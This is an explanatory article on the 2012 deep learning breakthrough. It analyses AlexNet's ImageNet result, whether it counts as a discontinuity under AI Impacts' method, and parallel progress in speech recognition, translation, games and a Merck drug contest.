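# The 2012 deep learning breakthrough as a case of surprise and discontinuity in AI progress

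## What happened between 2009 and 2012?

In the 2012 deep learning breakthrough, neural networks, a kind of machine learning that most specialists had given up on, overtook the established methods for recognising what is in a photograph. People date it to the autumn of 2012. That year Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and their supervisor Geoffrey Hinton, all at the University of Toronto, entered a neural network now called AlexNet in the ImageNet challenge, a yearly contest to label photographs with one of 1,000 categories. It won by about ten percentage points. Speech recognition had begun moving to neural networks in 2009, with less attention.

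### Neural networks, convolutional networks and GPUs

A neural network is a program made of layers of simple numerical units. Each unit takes numbers from the layer below, multiplies each one by a connection strength (a "weight"), adds up the results and puts the sum through a simple function. In most of AlexNet's layers a unit's output was

y = max(0, b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …)

where the x's are the inputs, the w's are the weights and b is a constant. A positive sum goes through unchanged and a negative one becomes zero. Pixel values go in at the bottom, and 1,000 probabilities come out at the top, one for each category. Deep learning is the training of networks with many such layers. AlexNet had eight, with 650,000 units and 60 million weights and constants to learn.

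The network learns its weights from labelled pictures, starting from random values. The training program runs a batch of pictures through the network, compares the output with the correct labels, and then works backwards from the top layer, calculating for each weight whether a small increase would have made the answer better or worse. This method is called backpropagation, and Hinton and two colleagues had popularised it in 1986. The program then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that improves the answer and takes the next batch. In *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012) went through their 1.2 million training pictures about 90 times. A network with so many weights can fit the quirks of its training pictures and then do badly on new ones. To counter this, they trained on random crops and mirror images and used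 "dropout", which randomly switched off units in two of the layers, each with a probability of one half.

A convolutional network is a neural network for images that applies the same small learned filters across the whole picture. An edge looks much the same wherever it appears, so the network doesn't have to learn to detect it separately at every position. AlexNet's first layer had 96 filters, each covering 11 by 11 pixels and moving across the image four pixels at a time. Each filter produces a map of where its pattern occurs, and the next layer applies its own filters to those maps. After training, the first-layer filters detected edges at various angles and coloured blobs, although no one had programmed them to. Yann LeCun had used convolutional networks to read handwritten digits some twenty years earlier. According to Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone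 by surprise*, AlexNet had one more layer than a network LeCun described in 1998 and a thousand times as many weights.

A GPU, or graphics processor, is a chip designed to draw video game graphics. An ordinary processor does calculations mostly in order, whereas a GPU has hundreds of small arithmetic units that work on different parts of the picture at the same time. Training a neural network also suits GPUs because it consists largely of multiplications and additions that can be done at the same time. In 2006 the chip maker Nvidia announced CUDA, a platform that let programmers use its GPUs for things other than graphics. Cireşan, Meier and Schmidhuber (2012) reported in *Multi-column Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification* that careful GPU code ran 50 to 100 times as fast as serial code on a standard computer. AlexNet took five to six days to train on two Nvidia gaming GPUs.

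### Hand-designed features

In the rival approach, people decided in advance what a program should measure in an image. The University of Oxford's 2012 entry, which the team described on the ImageNet (2012) results page, was typical. The program first took a dense grid of small patches from the photograph, at several sizes. For each patch it computed some colour statistics and SIFT, a standard set of measurements that summarises the directions in which brightness changes. It then condensed all the patches into two lists of about 135,000 numbers each, called Fisher vectors, which record how the picture's patches differ from what patches usually look like. Finally, a simple learning method called a linear support vector machine weighted those numbers to score each category.

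The old systems also learned from the labelled pictures, but they did not use them to learn how to describe an image. Researchers made progress by inventing better measurements or combining more of them. The 2012 runner-up, a team from the University of Tokyo, combined four kinds.

Speech recognition systems divided the work in a similar way. In the standard system, as described by Hinton, Deng and colleagues (2012) in *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition*, engineered preprocessing turned the sound wave into a short list of coefficients. A statistical model built from bell curves then scored how well each slice of sound fitted each possible speech sound, and a hidden Markov model handled the order and timing of the sounds. The neural networks that arrived in 2009 replaced the bell curves but left the hidden Markov model in place, and the first of them still took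 the engineered coefficients as input. The common summary that neural networks beat hand-designed features is therefore only partly right for speech, although it is right for images.

### The order of events

- June 2009: Deng, Dong and colleagues (2009), in *ImageNet*, present a collection of 3.2 million labelled photographs in 5,247 categories. Fei-Fei Li, who led the project, gets a poster session for it and no lecture slot. The collection later grows to about 15 million images in some 22,000 categories.
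- December 2009: Mohamed, Dahl and Hinton, in *Deep Belief Networks for phone recognition*, report a GPU-trained deep network that beats all earlier results on a standard test of recognising individual speech sounds, with 23.0% errors against 24.4% for the previous best.
- 2010: Li's group launches the ImageNet challenge. The best entry, which uses hand-designed features, has an error of 28.2%. The next year's winner, of the same general type, gets to 25.8%, according to the organisers' own history, Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues' *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014).
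- 2011: GPU-trained convolutional networks by Dan Cireşan and colleagues in Switzerland win a contest in recognising traffic signs, with fewer errors than people make. Jürgen Schmidhuber, who headed the team, counts it among a run of contest wins in *My First Deep Learning System of 1991 + Deep Learning Timeline 1962-2013* (2013).
- Autumn 2012: entries for the third ImageNet challenge close on 30 September. By the timetable of ImageNet (2012), participants get preliminary results on 8 October, the teams present their methods at a workshop in Florence on 12 October, and full results follow a day later.
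- November 2012: research groups at Toronto, Microsoft, Google and IBM publish the joint speech paper by Hinton, Deng and colleagues, reporting that deep networks now beat the older method on a range of tests.

### AlexNet's score

The main measure in the ImageNet challenge is top-5 error. For each photograph, the program lists its five best guesses out of 1,000 categories, and top-5 error is the share of photographs for which none of the five is the correct label. The organisers allowed five guesses because a photograph may show several things but has only one label. If a photograph of a dog with a ball is labelled "ball", a program can guess "dog" first and still be counted right, as long as "ball" is among its other guesses. Random guessing would give an error of 99.5%.

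Top-5 error is a forgiving measure. On the 2010 test photographs, AlexNet's top-5 error was 17.0%, but its single best guess was wrong 37.5% of the time.

In 2012 the winning error was 15.3%, against 26.2% for the Tokyo team in second place. On a test set of 100,000 photographs that is roughly 11,000 fewer mistakes. Many accounts give AlexNet's error as 16.4% instead. Both figures are official, because the Toronto team submitted two versions, and the paper by Krizhevsky and colleagues explains how they differ:

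| System | Training images | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, one network | contest set only | 18.2% |
| AlexNet, average of five networks | contest set only | 16.4% |
| AlexNet, average of seven networks | contest set; two of the seven first trained on the full ImageNet collection of 15 million | 15.3% |
| Tokyo runner-up, several classifiers combined | no extra data listed | 26.2% |

The 16.4% figure is better for comparing methods because it excludes the extra data. The lead over second place shrinks only slightly, from almost eleven points to just under ten. Averaging several networks doesn't account for the lead either, since a single network was eight points ahead of a runner-up that itself combined several models.

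The Toronto team also won the second task, which involved drawing a box around the object as well as naming it, with 33.5% error against the runner-up's 50.0%. The team did not enter the third task, telling apart more than 100 breeds of dog, which the Tokyo team won with hand-designed features.

### A jump, a surprise and a shift of money

Accounts of 2012 tend to conflate three claims. One is that measured performance jumped. The Tokyo team, the Oxford team and a joint team from Xerox and the French institute INRIA finished within one percentage point of one another, and AlexNet beat them by almost ten points using the same training data. The scores show this jump regardless of whether anyone expected it.

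Li had expected ImageNet to lead to breakthroughs in object recognition, but she was surprised that neural networks produced them. Understanding AI quotes her as saying, "Most of us saw the neural network as a dusty artifact". A later set of slides by Li and Deng, in *Where have we been?*, lists breakthroughs in object recognition among the outcomes they had expected from ImageNet, and puts the return of neural networks under "Unexpected Outcomes".

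Deep learning also attracted attention and money. Hinton and his two students set up a shell company in order to sell it to a large technology firm, and Google bought it within months for $44 million.

Large improvements, surprise and shifts in a field's direction do not always occur together. In February 2012 Cireşan and colleagues reported an error rate of 0.54% on traffic signs, a third of the next-best program's and half the human rate, but mainstream computer vision carried on as before. The 2009 speech result was an improvement of only 1.4 points, yet even Hinton was surprised by how good the group's speech results were that year, and within three years the research arms of three large companies were working on the same idea. A team that is about to train on a hundred times more data may also fully expect a jump that surprises everyone else.

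A discontinuity is a jump in a measure of performance that would have taken many years at the earlier rate, and its size is given in years of earlier progress. Suppose an error rate has been falling by two points a year and then falls by ten points in one year. That is five years' worth of progress in one, which puts the measure four years ahead of the old trend. If the error rate then goes back to falling by two points a year, the slope has not changed. A change of slope is a lasting change in the rate of progress, such as from two points a year to four, and it can happen without a discontinuity. Surprise is a gap between what observers expected and what happened, so someone who has not been following a field can be very surprised by steady progress.

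Forecasters and writers on AI risk still argue about the episode because it is one of the few large advances in AI with scores from both before and after. They want to know whether very powerful AI is likely to arrive abruptly or only after years in which weaker systems have already changed the world, since an abrupt arrival would leave far less time to notice dangers and respond. If 2012 broke with the trend, it is some evidence that AI can leap without much warning. If more data and faster chips should have led people to expect roughly this result, then observers missed the signs, and watching the right trends might work better next time. The scores alone do not settle the question. *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* (2020), from AI Impacts, a research group that collects historical cases of sudden technical progress, puts the jump at three to six years of earlier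 progress, depending on how the error is scaled, but it draws the trend from only two previous contests. People who agree about the numbers also draw different lessons from them. The leading AI companies have built their strategy on ever larger networks and datasets, which is one natural reading of AlexNet's success. Understanding AI suggests that the better lesson may be to distrust whatever the field currently takes for granted, including its belief in scale.

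## Did the ImageNet result break the earlier trend?

The ImageNet result did not break the earlier trend by AI Impacts' test, which requires a jump worth more than ten years of earlier progress. The group estimates that AlexNet's jump was worth three to six years. But it measured earlier progress from a single yearly step, between the 2010 and 2011 contests, and a slightly worse score for the 2011 winner could have reversed the verdict. The later contests are more informative. From 2012 to 2017, the winners cut the error by about a third a year on average, compared with 9% from 2010 to 2011. So 2012 was both a jump and the start of a much faster trend, which within two years had added more progress than the jump itself.

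### How AI Impacts measures a discontinuity

AI Impacts measures jumps in years, which lets it compare very different technologies. Under its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, a researcher collects the best result known at each date and decides whether the points before the jump look more like a straight line or an exponential curve. The old rate is the average yearly progress between the first and last of those points. The researcher divides the new improvement by the old rate and then subtracts the years that actually passed.

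If there is no progress for a century and then a century's worth arrives at once, the subtraction gives a discontinuity of zero, because the measure has only caught up with its trend.

AI Impacts calls a jump substantial if it equals at least ten years of progress at the previous rate, and large if it equals a hundred. Those thresholds suit ships or cotton gins, which people improved over many decades. The ImageNet challenge ran for only eight years, so a substantial jump would have had to equal more years of progress than the contest lasted.

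The group also has a separate label, "robust", for jumps that clearly depart from an established trend. If the earlier data are sparse or messy, a new point off the trend line shouldn't be very surprising, even if the calculation puts it many years ahead. The method needs at least two earlier points to define a trend, and ImageNet had only two.

### The calculation for AlexNet

The organisers' history, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, gives the lowest top-5 error rates for programs trained only on the contest's own data: 28.2% in 2010, 25.8% in 2011 and 16.4% in 2012. The error rate fell by 2.4 points in 2011 and by 9.4 points in 2012. At the 2011 rate, a 9.4-point fall would have taken 3.9 years. It took one, so AlexNet was about three years ahead of the trend.

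Raw error is a poor scale for this, though. AI Impacts points out that going from 50% error to 49% should be easier than going from 2% to 1%, yet each is an improvement of one point. Error also can't fall below zero, which limits how large a jump the scale can show. At 2.4 points a year, the 2011 winner was less than eleven years of progress from making no mistakes. Even a perfect program in 2012 would have been only 9.8 years ahead of the trend, so AlexNet could not have passed the ten-year bar on this scale.

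AI Impacts therefore tried two other scales. One is the logarithm of the error, which counts equal proportional cuts as equal progress, so going from 20% to 10% counts the same as going from 2% to 1%. The other is the reciprocal, 1 divided by the error, which is the average number of photographs a program classifies per mistake. The reciprocal gives even more credit for improvements when the error is already low, so going from 20% to 10% adds five photographs per mistake, while going from 2% to 1% adds fifty. On this scale, the results were 3.5 in 2010, 3.9 in 2011 and 6.1 in 2012.

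| Scale | Progress 2010–2011 | Progress 2011–2012 | 2012 step in earlier yearly steps | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw error, in percentage points | 2.4 | 9.4 | 3.9 | 2.9 |
| Natural logarithm of the error | 0.089 | 0.453 | 5.1 | 4.1 |
| Reciprocal of the error | 0.33 | 2.22 | 6.7 | 5.7 |

These figures round to the three, four and six years that AI Impacts reports. The group thinks the logarithm and the reciprocal are more plausible than raw error, and it lists the six-year figure among notable jumps of less than ten years. It does not choose between those two scales, and it could not do so from the data. Progress before 2012 should form a straight line on the right scale, but there are only two data points from that period, and two points form a straight line on any scale.

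To match ten years of progress at the earlier rate, AlexNet would have needed an error of 13.3% on the reciprocal scale or 9.7% on the logarithmic scale. The Toronto team's 15.3% entry, which used extra training images, matches about seven years on the reciprocal scale, so both official AlexNet scores fall short of ten years.

### How easily the verdict could change

The estimated size of the 2012 jump depends heavily on the 2011 score, which sets both the earlier rate of progress and the starting point of the jump. A worse result in 2011 makes earlier progress look slower and the 2012 step look bigger. The following figures apply AI Impacts' arithmetic to two invented scores for the 2011 winner, 1.2 points above and below the real one, with the other years unchanged. AI Impacts did not publish these figures.

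| 2011 winner's error | Raw error | Logarithm | Reciprocal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24.6% (invented) | 1.3 years | 2.0 years | 2.9 years |
| 25.8% (actual) | 2.9 years | 4.1 years | 5.7 years |
| 27.0% (invented) | 7.8 years | 10.5 years | 14.2 years |

If the 2011 score had been 27.0%, AlexNet would have passed the ten-year bar on two of the three scales. On the reciprocal scale, 26.6% would have been enough, which is less than one point worse than the real score. AI Impacts might still have declined to call the jump robust, since it describes the shape of the curve before AlexNet as entirely ambiguous. But its headline finding, that there was no discontinuity above ten years, would have been reversed.

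The 2011 winning score depended far more on which teams entered than on which photographs were chosen for the test. The test used 100,000 photographs, and the organisers calculated that the 2012 scores were accurate to within half a point, at 99.9% confidence. Only four teams entered the classification task in 2011, and the NEC team that had won in 2010 was not among them. The University of Amsterdam came second with an error rate of 31.0%, which was worse than the winning score in 2010. If the winners, from Xerox's European research centre, had not entered, the contest would have shown no progress before AlexNet, leaving no earlier rate of improvement to compare with AlexNet's gain.

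The organisers also changed the test, replacing 321 of the 1,000 categories in 2011 and another 90 in 2012, when they added the dog breeds. They consider the results comparable anyway, because the number of categories and the size of the training set stayed about the same. As a check, the methods can be compared on the 2010 photographs, where the 2010 winner had an error of 28.2%, the method behind the 2011 winner 25.7%, and a single AlexNet network 17.0%. Those figures put AlexNet 2.5, 3.5 and 4.8 years ahead on the three scales. The official scores put it somewhat further ahead, partly because the official 16.4% comes from averaging five networks.

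The 2012 photographs seem to have been slightly harder to classify. A single AlexNet network's error rate was about one percentage point higher on them than on the 2010 set. In its notes on the ImageNet results page, the joint Xerox and INRIA team estimated that better training had improved its results by about 2% over the previous year's approach. Yet its error rate was 27.1%, while Xerox had won in 2011 with 25.8%. If the test did get harder, the official scores understate the improvement in 2012. None of these corrections is large enough to settle whether AlexNet was three or seven years ahead.

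### Were the older methods running out?

In 2012 the runner-up's error was 26.2%, slightly worse than the 2011 winner's, so without the Toronto team the contest's best result would not have improved that year.

Individual teams were still improving quickly. The Tokyo group's error fell from 44.6% in 2010 to 36.0% in 2011 and 26.2% in 2012, a drop of almost ten points in the year AlexNet beat the previous winner by nine. But Tokyo was catching up with methods others had already shown to work. None of the leading programs with hand-designed features got clearly below 26%.

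*What Does an AI Revolution Look Like?*, a short post on the blog Entropic Thoughts, describes the first deep learning results as far above the ceiling that the older techniques implied. ImageNet's own analysis of the 2012 entries also found that AlexNet beat the Tokyo program in nearly every category.

Three contests may be too few to show that the older methods had reached a ceiling. The single flat year could also have been a temporary pause, and the test may have become harder. But AI Impacts' calculation assumes that the older methods would have kept improving at their 2010–2011 rate. If the flat year reflected a real slowdown, AlexNet was further ahead of where they would have been than the estimate of three to six years suggests.

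### A jump or a change of slope?

The contests after 2012 help show whether that year's result was a jump or a change in the trend's slope, since the two look the same in the year they happen. The organisers' history covers the winners up to 2014, *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) gives the exact figure for 2015, and *Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge (ILSVRC) 2017* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2017) gives the figures for 2016 and 2017.

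| Year | Winning top-5 error | Fall in percentage points | Fall as a share of the previous year's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 28.2% | – | – |
| 2011 | 25.8% | 2.4 | 9% |
| 2012 | 16.4% | 9.4 | 36% |
| 2013 | 11.7% | 4.7 | 29% |
| 2014 | 6.7% | 5.0 | 43% |
| 2015 | 3.57% | 3.1 | 47% |
| 2016 | 3.0% | 0.6 | 16% |
| 2017 | 2.25% | 0.8 | 25% |

The error rate fell by almost twice as many percentage points in 2012 as in any other year. Part of the reason 2012 looks like a leap followed by a gradual slowdown is that later falls in points had to shrink, since fewer than seven points were left to lose by 2014. The last column corresponds to the logarithmic scale, and it shows that the winners of 2014 and 2015 made larger proportional cuts than AlexNet. AlexNet cut the error rate by 36%, and the average cut over the next five years was 33% a year. On this scale, the 2012 result is roughly what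 one would expect from the first year of a new and faster trend, with hardly any extra jump.

Most of the lead that ImageNet winners built over the old trend came from faster progress after 2012 rather than from the 2012 jump itself. If the error rate had kept falling at its 2010–2011 pace on a logarithmic scale, it would have reached AlexNet's 16.4% in about 2016 and the 2017 winner's 2.25% in about 2038. AlexNet was therefore four years ahead of the old trend, the 2014 winner twelve years and the 2017 winner 21. AI Impacts' method does not count this extra lead as a discontinuity, which is reasonable because the group re-estimates the trend as new points arrive and accepts a faster pace as normal after two fast steps in a row.

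Another way to read the same numbers is to plot the negative logarithm of the winning error from 2010 to 2016, so that improvement goes upwards. The points rise roughly in a straight line, with a visible step in 2012. It is reasonable to call that step a discontinuity, and AI Impacts' study doesn't contradict this, since it also finds a step, of about four years on this scale. The disagreement is mostly over whether "discontinuity" means any visible break with the previous pace or, as AI Impacts uses it, a break worth ten years or more. The organisers' own history is consistent with both descriptions, since it mentions a "steady reduction" of error every year and also calls 2012 a "turning point".

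A straight line from the 2010 winner to the 2016 winner describes image recognition since 2012 quite well, but it is a poor guide to where the field was heading before. Its later points come from the convolutional networks that followed AlexNet, so it already includes the change AlexNet brought. The line corresponds to a 31% cut in error every year, which would have given 19% in 2011 and about 13% in 2012. AlexNet, at 16.4%, was behind the line, but the 2011 winner was further behind at 25.8%, so by this measure 2011 was the unusual year. One could argue that AlexNet only made up for a slow year, but nobody could have drawn this line in 2012.

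Some of the faster progress in the steeper part of the slope probably came from extra effort, because many more people were competing. Park and colleagues counted 15 entries in 2011, 29 in 2012, 81 in 2013 and 172 in 2016, and the best of 172 attempts will usually beat the best of 15 even if the typical attempt is no better. The scores are also harder to interpret when error rates are low, so the small cuts of 2016 and 2017 may partly reflect the limits of the test. In a sample of 1,500 test photographs, the organisers found five with the wrong label. About a quarter of the mistakes made by the 2014 winner, Google's GoogLeNet, were on pictures that contained several of the listed objects, where only one answer counted.

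The contest's second task, drawing a box around the object as well as naming it, had a different history. The winning error fell from 42.5% in 2011 to 34.2% in 2012, for the Toronto entry trained without extra pictures, then to about 30% in 2013, 25% in 2014 and 9% in 2015. The 2015 drop was the largest in both percentage points and proportion, and it came three years after neural networks took over. AI Impacts' method can't be used to assess the 2012 result on this task, because the task had run only once before.

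The 2012 result may have looked like a sudden break partly because its ten-point gain took programs past an ordinary person, which is likely to seem more dramatic than the same gain elsewhere on the scale. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet image classification* (2020) reports the error rates of five people without special training, which ranged from 11% to 26%, with a median of 19%. The winners of 2010 and 2011 did about as well as the worst of the five, or worse, and AlexNet was the first program to beat the median. The sample was small, and the volunteers had no time limit. An expert who had practised on 500 pictures had an error rate of 5.1%, which the contest winners didn't beat until 2015.

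### Longer records: PASCAL VOC and MNIST

ImageNet's record before 2012 is too short to show what normal progress looked like. The PASCAL VOC challenge, an older yearly contest with 20 categories such as bicycles, cats and sofas, gives a somewhat better view. It ran until 2012 and scored programs by average precision, which is high when a program ranks the pictures that contain an object above those that don't.

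*The Pascal Visual Object Classes Challenge*, by the contest's organisers Everingham, Eslami and colleagues, compares all the entries from 2009 to 2012 on the same test photographs. This was possible because from 2009 on the organisers had added new pictures each year without removing the old ones. The best scores were higher in 2012 than in 2009 for every category, but the improvement was gradual, and in some categories the best program did worse than the previous year's best. The 2009 winner had found a finer way to summarise image patches, and the 2010 winner combined such summaries with the output of an object detector. These refinements of the hand-designed approach produced the kind of progress one would expect from the first two ImageNet contests.

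After the PASCAL VOC contest ended, researchers applied convolutional networks already trained on ImageNet's photographs to the PASCAL ones. Some removed the network's last layer and used the rest as a ready-made way of describing images, while others continued the training on PASCAL pictures. Everingham and colleagues call the improvements in classification "impressive" and report a substantial gain in locating objects. AlexNet's lead therefore probably wasn't a peculiarity of one contest's categories or scoring. The evidence isn't fully independent, though, since much of the networks' ability came from training on ImageNet's photographs.

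Progress on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits that researchers have used as a test since 1998, showed no comparable break. The best programs misread about 0.7% of the digits in 1998, 0.4% in 2003, 0.39% in 2008 and 0.23% in 2012. The error rate fell by about the same proportion from 2008 to 2012 as from 1998 to 2003, and the later drop amounts to 16 fewer mistakes on a test of 10,000 digits. But convolutional networks were already among the best programs for MNIST in 1998, so they had no older method left to overtake in 2012, whereas hand-designed features had been winning every year on ImageNet and PASCAL VOC.

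## Did speech recognition and other fields jump at the same time?

Speech recognition jumped a year or so before image recognition, and by 2015 most language tasks had not jumped. Neural networks set a record for recognising individual speech sounds in 2009, cut errors on recorded phone calls by a third in 2011, won the ImageNet challenge in 2012 and took over translation from about 2016. Comparing fields helps show whether deep learning was a break only for image recognition, and how much the size of a jump depends on which older system it is measured against.

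### Speech recognition from 2009 to 2012

The 2009 result looked like ordinary progress. Mohamed and colleagues trained a network that made 6% fewer errors than the previous best on TIMIT, the standard test of recognizing individual speech sounds. According to Hinton and colleagues, another group achieved a similar improvement at about the same time by borrowing techniques from larger speech systems. By 2012 the older method's error rate was 21.7%, and the best neural network's was 20.5%. TIMIT is a small test, and gains on it don't always carry over to everyday speech.

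George Dahl, a member of the 2009 team, joined Microsoft as an intern in June 2010. Earlier deep networks had predicted phonemes, the few dozen basic sounds of a language. *Speech Recognition Leaps Forward* (Chang, 2011) recounts that Dahl's colleague Dong Yu proposed predicting senones instead, which are much shorter fragments of sound and number in the thousands. Researchers had commonly assumed that this was too many for a neural network. On spoken web searches, the new network got 30.4% of sentences wrong, compared with 36.2% for a strong older system.

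Frank Seide, also at Microsoft, then tried the method on Switchboard, a collection of telephone conversations between strangers. Accuracy on this task is usually measured by word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. Seide, Li and Yu (2011) reported in *Conversational Speech Transcription Using Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks* that the rate fell from 27.4% to 18.5% on calls from a 2003 test. The two systems compared had learned from the same 309 hours of recordings. Chang writes that Seide had hoped to cut errors by 16 to 20%. Training took about 20 days, and he tested the latest version every few hours as the reduction passed 20% and settled above 30%.

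Most of the gain came from using many layers. Hinton and colleagues report error rates for several versions of the network on calls from a 2000 test, where the older system had an error of 23.6%. A network with one layer between input and output did worse, at 26.0%. When the researchers gave it the five slices of sound on either side of the one it was classifying, the error fell to 22.4%. Spreading roughly the same number of weights over seven layers reduced the error to 17.1%, and later refinements reduced it to 16.1%.

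However, the older system in these comparisons was not the best one available. A stronger version was trained on 2,000 hours of calls, adjusted to each speaker and processed each recording several times. Its error was 18.6% on the 2003 calls and 17.1% on the 2000 calls. The neural network tied with it on one test and beat it by one percentage point on the other, using about a seventh of the recordings and a much simpler procedure. This was a big gain in efficiency but barely improved on the best score, whereas AlexNet was far ahead of the best older programs.

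The joint paper by the Toronto, Microsoft, Google and IBM groups compares the two methods on five tasks, with two test sets for Switchboard:

| Task | Hours of speech used to train the network | Older method | Deep network | Cut in errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switchboard, 2003 calls | 309 | 27.4% | 18.5% | 32% |
| Switchboard, 2000 calls | 309 | 23.6% | 16.1% | 32% |
| Google voice input | 5,870 | 16.0% | 12.3% | 23% |
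| Bing voice search (share of sentences wrong) | 24 | 36.2% | 30.4% | 16% |
| YouTube videos | 1,400 | 52.3% | 47.6% | 9% |
| Broadcast news | 50 | 18.8% | 17.5% | 7% |

Google's older system had learned from far more speech than the neural network, so 23% probably understates the network's advantage. Even so, much the same method cut error by a third on one task and by 7% on another. AlexNet's 36% cut would be the largest in this table, so a reader who knew only the ImageNet result would expect too much of deep learning elsewhere. IBM had a highly tuned older system for broadcast news. When its researchers used 430 hours of training speech and had a neural network supply the measurements for that system, the error fell only from 16.0% to 15.5%.

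### Had speech recognition stopped improving?

Microsoft's researchers presented their result as the end of a long standstill. Slides by Deng and Platt (2013) describe "no improvement for 10+ years", followed by a drop in the error rate from about 23% to under 15%. Before the neural networks arrived, Robert Fortner had also written that accuracy "flat-lined in 2001", in a 2010 essay quoted in Gizmodo's *Speech Recognition Isn’t Dead*.

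Progress on telephone speech was slower, but it continued until at least 2004. The figures below come mostly from a short history in *The IBM 2015 English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition System* (Saon, Kuo and colleagues, 2015). The 2011 figure is Microsoft's, and the 2017 figure is from *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (Saon, Kurata and colleagues, 2017).

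| Year | System | Test | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | older method | early Switchboard test | 43% |
| 2000 | older method, Cambridge | 2000 calls | 19.3% |
| 2004 | older method, IBM | 2004 calls | 15.2% |
| 2011 | deep network, Microsoft | 2000 calls | 16.1% |
| 2015 | deep networks, IBM | 2000 calls | 8.0% |
| 2017 | deep networks, IBM | 2000 calls | 5.5% |

The error rate fell by about 15% a year in the late 1990s and by 6% a year from 2000 to 2004. The later trend is hard to determine because the official tests of English telephone speech stopped. NIST, the US standards agency that ran them, held the last one in autumn 2004 and tested only recordings of meetings from 2005, according to its *Rich Transcription Evaluation*. A reader commenting on Econlib (2010) made a similar objection to Fortner's essay, noting that its Switchboard curve ended in 2002. If a chart shows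 a flat line from 2002 to 2011, part of that line covers years when nobody ran the test.

The size of the jump in speech recognition also depends on the baseline. In November 2012, Microsoft's Rick Rashid said that the new networks got one word in seven or eight wrong, down from one in four or five (Language Magazine, 2012). This fairly describes the gain over common systems, but IBM's best system had already reached about one word in seven in 2004.

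After 2011 the error rate fell by about 16% a year, much faster than in the early 2000s and close to the pace of the late 1990s. Some of this improvement came from more training data and better models of which words tend to follow one another. If the 6% yearly cuts of 2000 to 2004 had continued, the error rate would have been 7.9% in 2015, almost exactly what IBM achieved that year. On this rough calculation, deep learning first brought speech recognition back to its 2000 to 2004 trend and then moved ahead of it, reaching an error rate of 5.5% in 2017 against a projected 7.0%.

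The different tests make this calculation uncertain. The 2004 calls seem to have been harder, because one IBM network later had an error rate of 8.0% on the 2000 calls and 11.0% on the 2004 ones. Progress before 2004 was therefore probably faster than the table suggests, and the 2015 system may still have been behind the old trend. The latest scores also overstate the programs' accuracy, because 36 of the 40 speakers in the 2000 test appear in the training recordings. On calls between friends and relatives, IBM's 2017 system had an error rate of 10.3%, while the best human transcriber had 6.8%.

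Speech recognition had a clear change of slope after 2011, but it is much less clear whether it also had a discontinuity. The jump is large compared with an older system trained on the same data, but small or absent compared with the best older systems.

### Games, translation and language

In 2017 Sarah Constantin compared progress before and after deep learning across several fields on her blog, srconstantin. She found jumps in image and speech recognition and none in strategy games or language tasks. Translation and arcade games were unclear. The evidence behind these judgements was uneven:

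| Field | Evidence | Jump with deep learning? |
|---|---|---|
| Image recognition | ImageNet winners, 2010–2016 | yes, in 2012 |
| Speech recognition | word error rates over time, plus figures from the companies Nuance and Baidu | yes, in 2011 |
| Chess | playing-strength ratings of the best programs | no |
| Go | ratings of AlphaGo and a few earlier programs | not clearly more than its extra hardware and data would explain |
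| Arcade games | scores compared with a human tester's | unclear, with no earlier programs to compare |
| Translation | overlap with human translations | unclear |
| Other language tasks | best published scores on three tests | no |

Deep learning produced no jump in chess, mostly because people had hardly tried it there. Chess ratings jumped in 2008, but the program responsible used no deep learning, and Constantin attributes the jump to better hardware. The only deep learning program she lists, Giraffe, came out in 2015 and played about as well as ordinary chess programs of the late 1990s. The leading chess programs adopted neural networks later.

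The same problem affects the language tests, only one of which was a real test of deep learning. In the first, programs solved analogies from the SAT, the US college entrance exam, and none of the methods listed was deep learning. In the second, programs judged whether two passages meant the same thing, and an older mathematical technique had the top score. In the third, programs picked out the sentence that answers a question. Neural networks were first used on that test in 2014, and they did not improve sharply on the best programs of 2013.

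Translation programs are usually scored with BLEU, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how many words and short phrases a program's translation shares with a human one. The best programs in an official contest scored about 0.30 for Chinese to English in 2008 and 0.32 in 2012, while the top score for Arabic to English fell from 0.48 to about 0.40. Google's neural system of 2016 scored 0.404 for English to French and 0.263 for English to German. Those scores can't be combined with the contest scores to form a trend, because they are for different languages and for translation from English rather than into it. By Constantin's account, however, human judges rated Google's new translations 60 to 87% better. If the judges were right, most of the improvement didn't show up in BLEU scores.

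Constantin speculated that deep learning might suit sights and sounds better than words and symbols. Christopher Manning, a Stanford professor of linguistics and computer science, had raised a similar possibility two years earlier in *Computational Linguistics and Deep Learning* (2015). He observed that higher-level language tasks had seen no sudden error cuts of 25 or 50%, and thought it could easily stay that way. He attributed most of the gains so far to representing each word as a list of numbers, with similar lists for similar words, rather than to networks with many layers. But he also saw the power of deep networks in the first neural translation systems, published in 2014 and 2015.

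The breakthrough came later in language, but over the next few years neural networks took over translation and then nearly every other language task. Today's chatbots are neural networks too. Given the evidence at the time, it was reasonable to think language was an exception, but that turned out to be wrong.

### The Merck drug contest

Deep learning also won a drug research contest in 2012, by a smaller margin and with much less attention. For each of 15 targets in the body, the drug company Merck gave contestants numerical descriptions of molecules and laboratory measurements of how strongly each one acted on the target. Contestants had to predict the activity of molecules whose measurements Merck had held back. The score was R², roughly the share of the variation in measured activity that the predictions account for.

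A team led by Dahl, who had worked on the speech networks of 2009 and 2010, took first place. In *Multi-task Neural Networks for QSAR Predictions* (2014), the winners reported an improvement of about 15% over Merck's own method, while *Massively Multitask Networks for Drug Discovery* (2015) gives nearly 17%. The winning entry combined deep networks with an older statistical method called Gaussian process regression, so the improvement wasn't due to deep networks alone. Some chemists were sceptical of the result.

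Ma, Sheridan and other Merck researchers recall in a later study with Dahl, *Deep Neural Nets as a Method for Quantitative Structure−Activity Relationships*, that chemists used neural networks widely in the 1990s and then moved to methods that were faster and easier to train. One was the random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. Deep networks beat random forests on most of Merck's data in the study, but the average gain in R² was only 0.043, according to *Quantum Machine Learning for Chemistry and Physics* (2021).

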